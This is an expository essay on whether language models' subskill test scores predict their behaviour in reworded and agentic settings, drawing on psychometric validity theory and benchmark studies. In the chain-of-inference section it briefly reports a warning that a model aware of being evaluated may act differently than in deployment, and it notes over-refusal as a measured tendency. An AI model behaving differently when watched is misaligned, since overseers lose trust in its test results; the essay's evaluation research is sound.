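# Whether Subskill Scores Predict Language Model Behaviour in Reworded Scenarios

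## The question, its terms and an example

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, go through many tests before a company deploys them. Evaluators often test separate parts of reasoning, such as logic, estimating probabilities, weighing gains against losses, and moral judgement. They use the scores to infer how a model will act in situations the tests didn't include, because nobody can test every situation a model will meet in use. This inference can fail at several points, and a model that scores well on every part can still make a bad decision.

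In an invented example, a travel insurer runs a language model assistant that reads customers' questions and either answers them or passes them to a member of staff. A customer asks whether her policy will pay if she has to cancel a trip because of her father's illness, which began before she bought the policy. A right answer costs the insurer nothing, and passing the question on takes some of a colleague's time. A wrong answer costs the insurer far more than that time, because the customer books her trip relying on it and the insurer has to settle the dispute.

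To decide well, the assistant needs three subskills, which are components of reasoning that an evaluator can test separately. It has to solve the problem by finding the clause on earlier illness and applying it to the dates. It has to judge its confidence, meaning how likely its reading of the clause is to be right. And it has to weigh the payoffs. It should pass the question on if the chance of a mistake multiplied by the cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of the colleague's time. Given numbers for the two costs, this rule sets a minimum confidence for answering.

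Researchers have studied the same decision under other names. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) divides it into the same three parts, labelled the downstream task, confidence estimation and reasoning with expected values. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tests eight models on it, using records of real human decisions about hotel bookings, loan applications, online comments and films. The choice of three subskills is arbitrary, however. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) lists 91 subskills in 14 domains, and an evaluator using that list could divide the insurer's case much more finely.

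### One case in three forms

An exam can present the customer's question in one paragraph that gives the clause and the two dates, offers four possible answers and states the scoring. The model gains a point for the right letter, loses more than a point for a wrong one, and scores zero for the letter N, which stands for declining to answer. Wu and colleagues used this kind of prompt with questions from medical licensing exams and other multiple-choice tests. Each question or task like this is called an item. Other items isolate one subskill. For these, the evaluator can remove the option to decline, ask only for a confidence between 0 and 100, or offer a bet at known odds that doesn't involve insurance. The model's subskill score is its result on a set of these items.

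Now the customer writes the message herself. She apologises for its length, brings up the father's illness in the third paragraph and never mentions a clause. The insurer's standing instructions give the costs of a mistaken answer and of a colleague's time in ordinary prose. The facts, the right answer and the relative payoffs are the same as in the exam item, so this is a rewording, which means a change of wording, order or surface story that leaves the correct answer or the payoffs the same.

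A rewording can do harm in two ways. The assistant may overlook the date in the third paragraph and misread the policy, which is a loss of accuracy. Or it may read the policy as before but choose differently because the instructions describe the same payoffs in another way. This is a framing effect, a change of choice caused by how equivalent options are described. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) built sets of instructions to detect it. One version tells the model to act when the probability of an event is above 33 percent. Another counts a missed case twice as much as a false alarm, and another offers a bet at 2:1 odds. Anyone who maximises expected payoff will choose the same way under all of them.

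The case changes again when the assistant works as an agent. A scaffold, the software around the model, makes it an agent by giving it a customer database, a search over policy documents, a memory of earlier steps and a way to send replies. The assistant has handled sixty tickets since the morning when the question about the father arrives in a ticket about a changed flight. It must first find out which version of the policy the customer holds, but an earlier search has left the wrong year's version in its memory. Nobody lists the options or asks how sure it is. If it sends the reply, it has decided to answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that an agent that makes a tool call or commits a change has thereby chosen not to ask for guidance.

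The agent also faces this choice more than once. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior agent that decides at every step whether to hand its task to a senior one. The agent should hand over when its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, which depends on how reliable the senior agent is, how serious an error would be, how much of a burden asking is and how much work remains. Because less work remains as the agent progresses, the same confidence can justify handing over early in a ticket and finishing alone near its end.

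Moving from the exam to the ticket queue involves a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations a model was tested on and those it is used in. Rewording keeps the answer or the payoffs fixed by design, but in the queue both may change, along with the task length, the mix of topics and the tools.

### What a score stands for

Anyone can calculate the share of policy items that the assistant gets right. "Sound reasoning about insurance policies" is a construct, the unobserved quality that the test is meant to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between the two with the International Mathematical Olympiad. A high score on Olympiad problems is fair evidence that a system can also solve textbook linear algebra problems, but much weaker evidence of expert human reasoning, which also includes common sense and adaptability.

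Constructs can also be either capabilities or propensities, and the difference matters to the insurer. A capability is what a model can do, and more of it never lowers the chance of success. The insurer would always accept an assistant that reads policies better, for example. A propensity is what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise, and both too much and too little can harm. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call the range between these extremes an "ideal band". They give the choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50 percent chance of 30 dollars and a 1 percent chance of 500 dollars. The expected values are 10, 15 and 5 dollars. A somewhat too cautious model takes the certain 10 dollars, a reckless one takes the 1 percent chance of 500, and only a model whose risk aversion lies in between takes the 50 percent chance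 of 30, which has the highest expected value.

Readiness to pass questions on also has such a band. An assistant with too little of it promises cover that does not exist, and one with too much forwards everything and saves no work. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured a closely related tendency to answer beyond what one knows, which they call ultracrepidarianism.

One wrong reply to the customer is not enough to tell which kind of construct was at fault. The assistant may have been unable to interpret the clause, or it may have been able to tell that its reading was doubtful and answered anyway. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is displaying it successfully. An assistant that gives good confidence estimates when asked may never use them when it isn't asked.

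### Two meanings of "predict"

Suppose the insurer has exam scores for five assistants. If it wants to know which one will make the fewest costly mistakes with customers, it needs a ranking of the models. If it has already bought one and wants to know whether that assistant will answer the question about the father or pass it on, it needs a case-by-case forecast for that model. People say that test scores "predict behaviour" in both senses, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

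A ranking of models can be nearly perfect while forecasts of individual answers are poor. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had a model write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, then gave the originals and paraphrases to 34 models. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for two identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones, stayed above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. Yet most models lost accuracy, and on 15 to 30 percent of the questions the average model gave at least two different answers across the six versions. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may be out of date, but the reason for the pattern is general. A ranking compares averages. If rewording makes every model fail on a tenth of the questions, all the averages fall together and the order stays the same, whichever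 questions those are. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether a model will correctly answer the one question the customer has asked.

Even the stability of rankings depends on which models are compared. Accuracy in that experiment ranged from chance level to 87 percent, and gaps that large are hard to reverse. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 15 models under prompts that ranged from generic to specific and found a mean tau of only about 0.6. Models in the middle of the table scored so closely that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move one by several places. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 13 models ranked by how often they gave unsafe responses under different tests. The top and bottom of the ranking were fairly steady, but one model tuned for finance moved across nine positions. The models on an insurer's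 shortlist probably have similar scores, like those in the middle of such a table.

Predicting single cases well does not guarantee a good ranking of models either. Smolin and Wilder inferred a number from a model's responses to some prompts about a case, read it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to forecast the same model's responses to other prompts about that case. For highly capable models, the forecasts sorted pairs of outputs correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. This is strong evidence of consistency, but a consistent model can still be useless, as an assistant that declines to answer every question would be. Among the smaller models that Lunardi and colleagues tested, the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent. If evaluators had exact forecasts for every model over a fair sample of cases, they could rank the models by adding up the forecasts. They usually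 have only a predictor that separates one model's likely failures from its likely successes. Such a predictor can sort perfectly and still underestimate the number of failures for one model and overestimate it for another.

Psychologists know the underlying problem from studying people. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example that faster people are often more accurate than slower people, yet any one person becomes less accurate when hurrying. In the paper's data from more than 4,000 children and adolescents, links between brain activity and behaviour across individuals often reversed within individuals. A pattern across individuals holds within each of them only if they all follow the same statistical model and that model stays stable over time.

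Something similar could easily happen to the insurer. Among its five assistants, the ones that pass fewer questions on may make fewer mistakes, but only because stronger models need less help. If the insurer concludes that passing fewer questions on reduces mistakes, and tells its assistant to do so, the assistant will probably make more mistakes.

An average can also mislead about a single model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used how often a model escalated to infer how accurate it implicitly judged itself to be. For GPT-5-mini, this estimate averaged 80 percent, close to its true accuracy of 78 percent, because errors in different conditions cancelled out. In particular conditions, the estimate was as much as 38 percentage points too low (on loan applications) or 27 points too high (on toxic comments).

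### The chain of inference

Getting from exam scores to the ticket queue takes several steps, and each needs its own evidence. Crooks, Kane and Cohen, writing about educational tests, described assessment as a chain of eight linked stages with threats to validity at every link. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, bring this way of thinking to machine learning. They borrow from Kane the picture of a bridge, in which one failing span may sink the conclusion even if the others hold. The insurer's bridge has five spans:

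1. From score to skill. The assistant's marks on policy items have to come from an ability to read policies, and not, say, from having met the items in training. The reverse inference is no safer. Fang and colleagues note that failure on a reasoning task may reflect weak reasoning, limits of memory or attention, or poor coordination among them.
2. From single skills to skills combined. An assistant that reads clauses, rates its confidence and evaluates bets well in separate tests must do all of this within one reply. Wu and colleagues found that models from 2024 handled payoffs much more sensibly in a bare gamble than when they also had a question to solve.
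3. From one wording to another. What the assistant does with the tidy exam paragraph has to survive the customer's rambling message, and the insurer's choice of words for the costs.
4. From judgement to choice. If the assistant puts its chance of being right at 60 percent, its decision should fit that figure. In the experiments of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, the accuracy that models credited themselves with was largely unrelated to the level of accuracy at which they switched from escalating to acting.
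5. From test question to agent. The choice has to stay the same amid tools, memory and a long queue. It also has to stay the same when the model does not take the situation for a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the word "evaluability" for the property of a model that lets developers trust its test results to carry over to deployment, and warns that it may break down in a model sufficiently aware of being evaluated.

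The five links together are less reliable than each one alone. If each held in nine cases out of ten, independently of the others, all five would hold in about six out of ten.

How reliable each link must be depends on which kind of prediction the insurer wants. For a ranking, scores can drop at every link as long as they drop about equally for all models. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe this happening with ImageNet, an image recognition test. When other researchers rebuilt its test set from scratch, models did 11 to 14 percent worse but kept the same order. A forecast of what one assistant will tell one customer can't tolerate such drops, because an error at any link can change the reply.

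Evaluators can also rely on fewer assumptions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes taking the openings of real past conversations, having the new model write the next response to each, and checking the results. The insurer could do this with last month's messages and would no longer have to guess how customers phrase their questions, although a single response still leaves out most of what an agent does in a day.

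## How the validity of a test score is checked

Psychologists have long had to justify the first link in the insurer's chain, the step from a score to a skill. They need evidence that an intelligence test or a depression questionnaire reflects the construct it is named after. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association considered what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) presented the committee's four types of validity and developed the newest, construct validity.

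To check predictive or concurrent validity, investigators compare test scores with an outcome, which psychologists call the criterion. As Cronbach and Meehl describe the procedure, the investigator gives people the test, obtains an independent measure of the criterion for the same people, and calculates the correlation between the two. A correlation, written r, is 1 when two measures rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. A high correlation is evidence of predictive validity if the criterion is measured after the test, and of concurrent validity if both are measured at about the same time. Content validity depends on whether the items are a fair sample of the subject. Construct validity becomes an issue when no single outcome defines the quality being tested, as with reasoning, and the evidence has to come from several sources.

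Later theorists, following Samuel Messick, treated all of these as evidence for one thing, the interpretation of the score. Salaudeen and colleagues prefer to keep the types separate when judging AI systems, because a benchmark that fails as a measure of reasoning may still support a narrower claim. They also list external validity, which is whether a result holds in other settings.

Designers of language model tests use these checks unevenly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a new benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Only 53.4 percent of the 445 papers gave any evidence of construct validity. The new benchmark was compared with benchmarks for similar qualities in 35.2 percent of the papers and with a more realistic setting in 31.2 percent,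 and 16 percent reported an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test. Although 78.2 percent defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, nearly half of those definitions were contested. The search ended with papers from 2024. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately.

### Reliability

Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result when repeated or given in an equivalent form. It is easier to check on a language model than on a person, because a model without memory of earlier sessions gains nothing from practice.

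The simplest method is to run the same items again. A model normally picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, so it can answer the same question differently on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how random these choices are. At temperature zero the runs agree almost perfectly, but only because the evaluator has removed one source of chance. An evaluator can also write an alternate form, a second set of items that test the same thing. Lunardi and colleagues used paraphrases for this purpose. A third method is to keep the questions and shuffle the answer options. If a model tends to choose option A, its score will change with the position of the right answers.

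Each method produces two sets of scores for the same models, and the correlation between the sets estimates the reliability. In theory, this number is the share of the differences between models that is real:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of error)

Suppose the true scores of a varied group of models have a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 5. The reliability is 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8. On a shortlist of similar models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the same test has a reliability of 9 ÷ 34, or about 0.26. A reliability figure from a public leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to the test's reliability on the insurer's five candidates.

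Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran something close to an alternate-form check in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They compared their results with those of HELM, an older collection of benchmark results whose prompts, unlike theirs, included worked examples. On ten benchmarks, the model rankings from the two sources correlated at 0.74 on average. On four others, where a model had to write a short answer that exactly matched a stored one, the average was 0.25, probably because models without examples to copy formatted their answers differently. Only three models appeared in both sources, so swapping two neighbours in a ranking lowers a correlation from 1 to 0.5. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but formatting is a plausible cause, and it is unrelated to the skills under test.

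An evaluator who has run a test only once can measure its internal consistency instead of repeating it. Internal consistency is how well the parts of a test agree with one another, and it is usually measured with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For k parts with an average correlation of r̄, alpha is k × r̄ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r̄). In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) grouped benchmark tasks by statistical similarity and reported an alpha of 0.836 for tasks within a group. Four tasks with an average correlation of 0.56 would give the same value.

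### Noise and small samples

Unreliable measures hide real relations. If chance affects both the test and the outcome, the correlation between them comes out lower than the correlation between the underlying qualities:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of test × reliability of outcome)

Measurement error lowers the correlation observed between two measures, an effect psychologists call attenuation. Suppose the true correlation between skill at judging confidence and sensible escalation is 0.8. If the insurer's test of the skill has a reliability of 0.7 and its count of sensible escalations has a reliability of 0.8, the insurer should expect to observe a correlation of 0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.60.

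Researchers can invert the formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. This correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent, but often they aren't. If both the test and the outcome use multiple-choice questions, a preference for option A affects both and can raise the correlation. The correction also doesn't improve forecasts, since the insurer has to make them from the noisy score.

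A correlation estimated from only a few models is imprecise. Its 95 percent interval is calculated by converting the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), adding and subtracting 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of models, and converting both ends back to correlations. For an observed correlation of 0.6 among ten models, z is 0.69 and the margin is 0.74. The interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89, which is compatible with both no relation and a very strong one. For the same correlation, the interval would run from 0.39 to 0.75 with 50 models, and from −0.60 to 0.97 with the insurer's five assistants.

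Maimon and colleagues averaged each model's scores on the skills they had found and compared the averages with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The correlation was 0.73, but only 13 models appeared in both lists, so the confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. Leaving out one model at a time gave nearly the same correlation each time, so no single model accounts for it, but a different set of 13 models could still give a different result.

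The number of models in a study can overstate how much evidence it has. Models from the same developer's family share training data and methods, so ten models from three families provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families when they calculated their intervals.

### What the items cover

A perfectly repeatable test can still leave out most of its subject. The usual check on content validity is to list what the subject includes and compare the test items with the list. Medicine suits this check because it has detailed catalogues of its concepts. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) used one to compare doctors' notes from a large academic hospital with MedQA, a benchmark made from US medical licensing questions. MedQA covered a range of clinical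 situations but favoured diagnosis over treatment. The real notes also contained many more medical concepts per case, since exam questions leave out whatever the candidate doesn't need. The insurer's tidy exam paragraph differs from its customer's long message in the same way.

Some gaps in coverage occur because test items were chosen for convenience. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3 percent of benchmarks took their items only from readily available datasets, and that fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. Their example is a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and therefore uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam will not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

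Whole fields of research can have the same fault. Fang and colleagues used language models to label 15,934 papers from 2023 to 2025 by the subskills they studied. In 10 of the 14 domains, a single subskill appeared in at least 90 percent of the papers that studied the domain directly. Of the 100 papers that studied moral reasoning directly, all covered moral judgement, 20 covered moral motivation (commitment to act on a judgement), and 11 covered moral implementation (carrying it out). Coverage of metacognition, a model's monitoring and regulation of its own thinking, was more even. Of 482 papers, 98.3 percent dealt with monitoring and 57.1 percent with regulation.

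The labels are imperfect. When two experts labelled a sample of 50 papers by domain, their agreement was 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and agreement on subskills wasn't checked. But labelling errors are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 100 to 11. The neglected parts also matter most for predicting behaviour, while a high score for moral judgement is mostly evidence about verdicts.

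### Agreement and separation between tests

If two tests measure the same construct, models that do well on one should do well on the other, which is called convergent validity. Tests of different constructs should agree less, which is called discriminant validity. Both are necessary, because two "logic" tests that agree closely may agree just as closely with a history quiz. Psychologists prefer to measure several constructs by several methods each, so that they can see whether scores agree because the tests share a construct or because they share a method.

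Desai and colleagues adapted this design to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which remained after they removed those with formatting problems or too little spread between models. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was designed to measure and correlated the model rankings. Benchmarks for the same capability ranked the models similarly, but so did benchmarks for different capabilities. Reasoning tests, for example, agreed with knowledge tests about as closely as with each other. Only summarisation was clearly distinct from the other capabilities. Safety benchmarks often disagreed even when they were meant to measure the same thing, and many correlations were near or below zero within the groups for bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content. These tests may still be good, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things, but a score on one such test is then poor evidence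 about the rest.

Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers. They hid a fifth of the answers to each pair of benchmarks and predicted them from the rest, first assuming that each model had one ability behind both benchmarks and then assuming two. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For a reasoning test and a knowledge test, assuming two abilities raised the AUROC by only 0.011, less than the 0.016 increase for two reasoning tests.

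It added 0.062 for tests of refusal paired with tests of over-refusal (rejecting harmless requests). Models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. Refusal is a propensity that causes harm when it is too strong or too weak, so an evaluator who tests only for refusal will reward a model that refuses everything.

Desai and colleagues tried to predict how strongly each pair of benchmarks would correlate, and found that the scoring format mattered more than the construct they were meant to measure. Sharing a format (multiple choice, exact match, or free text graded by another language model) had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for sharing a construct. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and sharing a construct no longer helped the prediction. An insurer that uses multiple-choice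 scores to predict free-text replies is predicting from one of these two groups to the other.

Discriminant checks can also show that a test measures something other than what its name suggests. BBQ presents short social scenes and scores a model for choosing "not answerable" when the text doesn't settle the question. Its accuracy score is supposed to reflect bias, but its model rankings correlate more strongly with those of reasoning tests than with those of other bias tests. A model may choose the stereotyped answer because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

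### General ability and model size

Two tests can correlate without sharing any particular skill. If each correlates at 0.8 with some general ability, and the other influences on their scores are unrelated, the tests will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports the same average correlation for 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects.

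Model size is one likely source of such a pattern, because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. The models in this sample ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When Kearns subtracted the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounts for some of the correlation but far from all of it. Differences in training data and method could produce the rest, as could real overlap between the skills.

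An evaluator can make a similar correction for a single pair of tests with a partial correlation, which estimates how two measures would relate among models of equal size:

partial r = (r₁₂ − r₁ₛ × r₂ₛ) ÷ √((1 − r₁ₛ²) × (1 − r₂ₛ²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the tests, and r₁ₛ and r₂ₛ are their correlations with the logarithm of size. If the tests correlate at 0.64 with each other and at 0.7 with log size, the partial correlation is only 0.29.

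General ability also weakens the evidence from internal consistency. Any four of Kearns's puzzle sets would have an alpha of 0.88 if they correlated at the average of 0.64. That is higher than the 0.836 that Maimon and colleagues give as evidence that their groups of tasks reflect distinct skills.

Researchers use factor analysis to look for skills behind a table of scores. It explains many scores by a few latent variables, called factors, which are inferred from several observed responses. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a language model's factors plus an error specific to that test. Kearns argues that standard factor models leave out the language model's size and so treat its effect on scores as a capability. An alternative method, observational scaling laws, condenses the scores into a few components and uses them to predict performance on new tasks. It has no separate term for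 measurement error, so the quirks of a test, such as an awkward answer format, affect the capability estimates.

Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches in two steps:

capability = weight × log(size) + remainder

transformed score = loadings × capabilities + error

The remainder is what makes one language model more skilled than another of the same size. The loadings measure how much each capability matters for a given test, and the error term covers whatever is peculiar to that test. Before fitting the statistical model, Kearns transformed the scores to account for the floor that guessing sets under multiple-choice results and the S-shaped curve that scores tend to follow as language models grow.

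In the ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation that the tests shared, and it correlated fairly closely with model size. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. The second had the most weight on tasks such as sarcasm and causal judgement, and the third on tracking changes over many steps. Kearns concludes that the supposed general ability was a proxy for model size.

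The results support a weaker conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version with the transformed scores but no size term, and its main factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent. The transformation therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, while the size term seems to have had little effect. All three large factors in the structured model still correlated with size.

The structured model's advantage in prediction is also uncertain. Kearns held out one puzzle set at a time, fitted each method to the lowest 80 percent of scores on that set, and predicted the top 20 percent. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for size alone. The difference between the structured model and observational scaling laws was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70 percent of it came from a single puzzle set. But both methods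 did much better than size alone, so the pattern of a language model's scores contains predictive information that its size doesn't.

Factor studies also disagree on how many skills there are. Kearns used five factors. An earlier study by Burnell and colleagues found three, one by Ilić and Gignac found two, and Maimon and colleagues found eight across 60 models and 44 tasks. The eight factors were stable when Maimon and colleagues removed models or tasks, but their labels, which language models generated, can overstate what the factors measure. For example, the factor named "social and ethical judgment" has no positive loading above 0.38, and one of its two strongest positive loadings is on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

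### Whether a construct needs a network

These results raise the question of what "reasoning" means if tests of it can't be told apart from tests of knowledge. Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of stated relations between the construct, other constructs and things that can be observed. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that language model research should adopt this view.

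Under this proposal, researchers write down the network before they build any test. For reasoning, they might start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which divides reasoning into narrower tasks such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms. The network would predict that reasoning rises with working memory and is independent of emotional intelligence. The researchers then build and validate a benchmark for each narrow task, combine the results into capability scores, and check whether the correlations across many models match the predictions. If they don't match, the researchers must revise the tests or the network.

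Freiesleben defends this account against two rivals. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the quality it measures exists and differences in that quality cause differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too strict for language models, because research on their internal workings has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Messick and Michael Kane judge validity by whether the evidence supports each inference people draw from a score. This avoids the question of whether the quality exists, but Freiesleben thinks it gives little help in defining the construct.

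Borsboom replies to network theorists that correlations are never enough, and that few psychological terms can be defined by their relations to others. Freiesleben answers that psychologists' networks have been sparse because people tire of taking tests, whereas researchers can give one model hundreds. Any real causes should also produce correlations, so a match with the network is at least a necessary condition for validity. However, psychology offers little practical precedent. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity with such networks.

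Starting from a theory of human abilities is the most doubtful part of the plan. Freiesleben starts there because people who hear that a model can "reason" will understand the word as they do for humans, and he accepts that the network may need revision. Kearns considers it a mistake to carry whole theories over from cognitive science, since no parameter count predicts a person's abilities. He also reports that Ilić and Gignac tried to sort a leaderboard's tasks by the Cattell–Horn–Carroll abilities and could not get an acceptable fit. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmarks first. That is reasonable while benchmarks are poor, but a researcher who always blames them would not discover a mistake in the theory.

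If the insurer can count costly mistakes on real tickets, it can correlate its exam scores with that count without having to define "reasoning". A network becomes useful when there is no outcome to count, for instance when the insurer wants to infer from success with travel policies that an assistant will cope with a new line of health insurance. That inference assumes the exam measures a reasoning ability that both kinds of work require, so the insurer needs evidence that such an ability exists.

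### Testing a prediction

Alaa and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of whether exam scores predict performance at work. They matched each MedQA question to ten notes about real patients in which the doctor's plan involved the same drug or diagnosis, then gave seven models both the questions and the cases.

| Model | Accuracy on MedQA | Accuracy on patient cases | Accuracy on cases matched to questions it got right |
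|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

MedQA was no use for ranking the models here. Alaa and colleagues call the correlation modest, but the first two columns of figures correlate at −0.06, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.78 to 0.73. That interval is too wide to tell whether MedQA would rank other models well. GPT-4 also often gave no answer on the real notes, which lowered its score for a reason that may have little to do with medical knowledge.

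The exam was slightly better at predicting single cases. Knowing that a model had answered the matching question correctly raised its expected accuracy on the case by 1 to 14 percentage points, which Alaa and colleagues judge a small gain. The models are old and the cases came from one medical centre, so it is unknown whether the results hold for newer models or other centres. The design is still good because it used an outcome from outside the test.

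A sound predictive test measures the outcome separately from the score. If an insurer asks an assistant in one prompt how confident it is and whether it would escalate, the assistant can make its second answer fit the first. The insurer should record the decision in another session, preferably as the free text customers see, because a shared format can inflate the correlation.

A validity check should also hold out some wordings, because a predictor fitted to one set of prompts may capture patterns specific to those prompts. The predictor has to work on versions that were not used to fit it. All paraphrases of a question must stay on the same side of the split, or the predictor will be tested on questions whose answers were effectively used to fit it.

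Comparing subskill scores with a baseline shows whether they improve prediction. For ranking models, the obvious baselines are model size and average score on all available tests. For single cases, the baseline is the model's overall success rate, which the last column of the table has to beat. More elaborate predictors, such as those that rate how much of each ability a question requires, must also beat the baseline. In the comparison with Chatbot Arena by Maimon and colleagues, the average of the eight skill scores correlated with people's preferences at 0.73, while a plain average of the task scores reached about 0.86. The skill scores therefore did not improve prediction of that ranking, though they may explain more about a model.

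Researchers also have to fix the prediction in advance. One of the 44 tasks, which requires a model to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, correlated with the Arena ranking at about 0.97. Maimon and colleagues found it by looking through all the tasks after they knew the ranking. With 13 models, the best of 44 unrelated tests would typically reach a correlation of about 0.6 by luck, so luck alone is unlikely to explain 0.97. But the figure probably overstates the correlation for new models. To test this, a researcher would have to name that task now, state the expected correlation, and wait for 13 new models.

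## Predicting success on new tasks from ability profiles

An average score gives every question the same chance of success. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved 79.8 percent of the problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but that figure doesn't show which problems it will fail. To forecast whether a model will answer a particular question correctly, an evaluator needs information about the question as well as the model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides this information by rating how much of each subskill a question demands. Its method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), provides the strongest evidence so far that separate measurements of reasoning can forecast success on tasks new to a model. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in April 2026.

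### From demands to a forecast

The researchers first wrote 18 rubrics for rating the questions. Eleven cover components of thinking, such as logical reasoning, recognising the limits of one's knowledge, and working out what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared before in books, in tests or on the internet, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to finish the task.

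Every rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, and the levels have roughly the same meaning on each. At level 3, a random group of 1,000 people has a 95 percent chance of including someone who answers correctly, and each further level multiplies the size of the group by ten. A classic puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a random guess will fail, which is 75 for a question with four options.

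GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, applied the rubrics. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions, with three rating each question, and discussed the cases on which they differed widely. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good.

The evaluator then runs a model on the rated questions and, for each rubric, plots its success rate against the demand level. Most questions demand several subskills at once, so the plot for one subskill uses only questions that demand no other subskill at a higher level. The model's ability score for that subskill is the demand level at which an S-shaped curve fitted to the points falls to 50 percent success. The 18 scores together are the model's ability profile.

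Llama-3.1-405B correctly answered 62 percent of 3,785 questions dominated by knowledge of natural science, and its ability score for that knowledge was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its accuracy to below 40 percent, but its ability score would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each difficulty level would not change. Unlike the results of a factor analysis, the ability score also doesn't depend on which other models the evaluator has tested.

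The curve also explains how a small increase in demand can cause a large loss of accuracy. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues discuss a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from (trained on the output of) the larger DeepSeek-R1. It solved 61.8 percent of the easier problems in an olympiad mathematics set and 13.3 percent of the harder ones. The reasoning demands of the easier problems cluster around level 3 and those of the harder ones around level 4, which is where this model's curve is steepest. A much stronger or much weaker model may lose fewer than ten percentage points between the same two groups.

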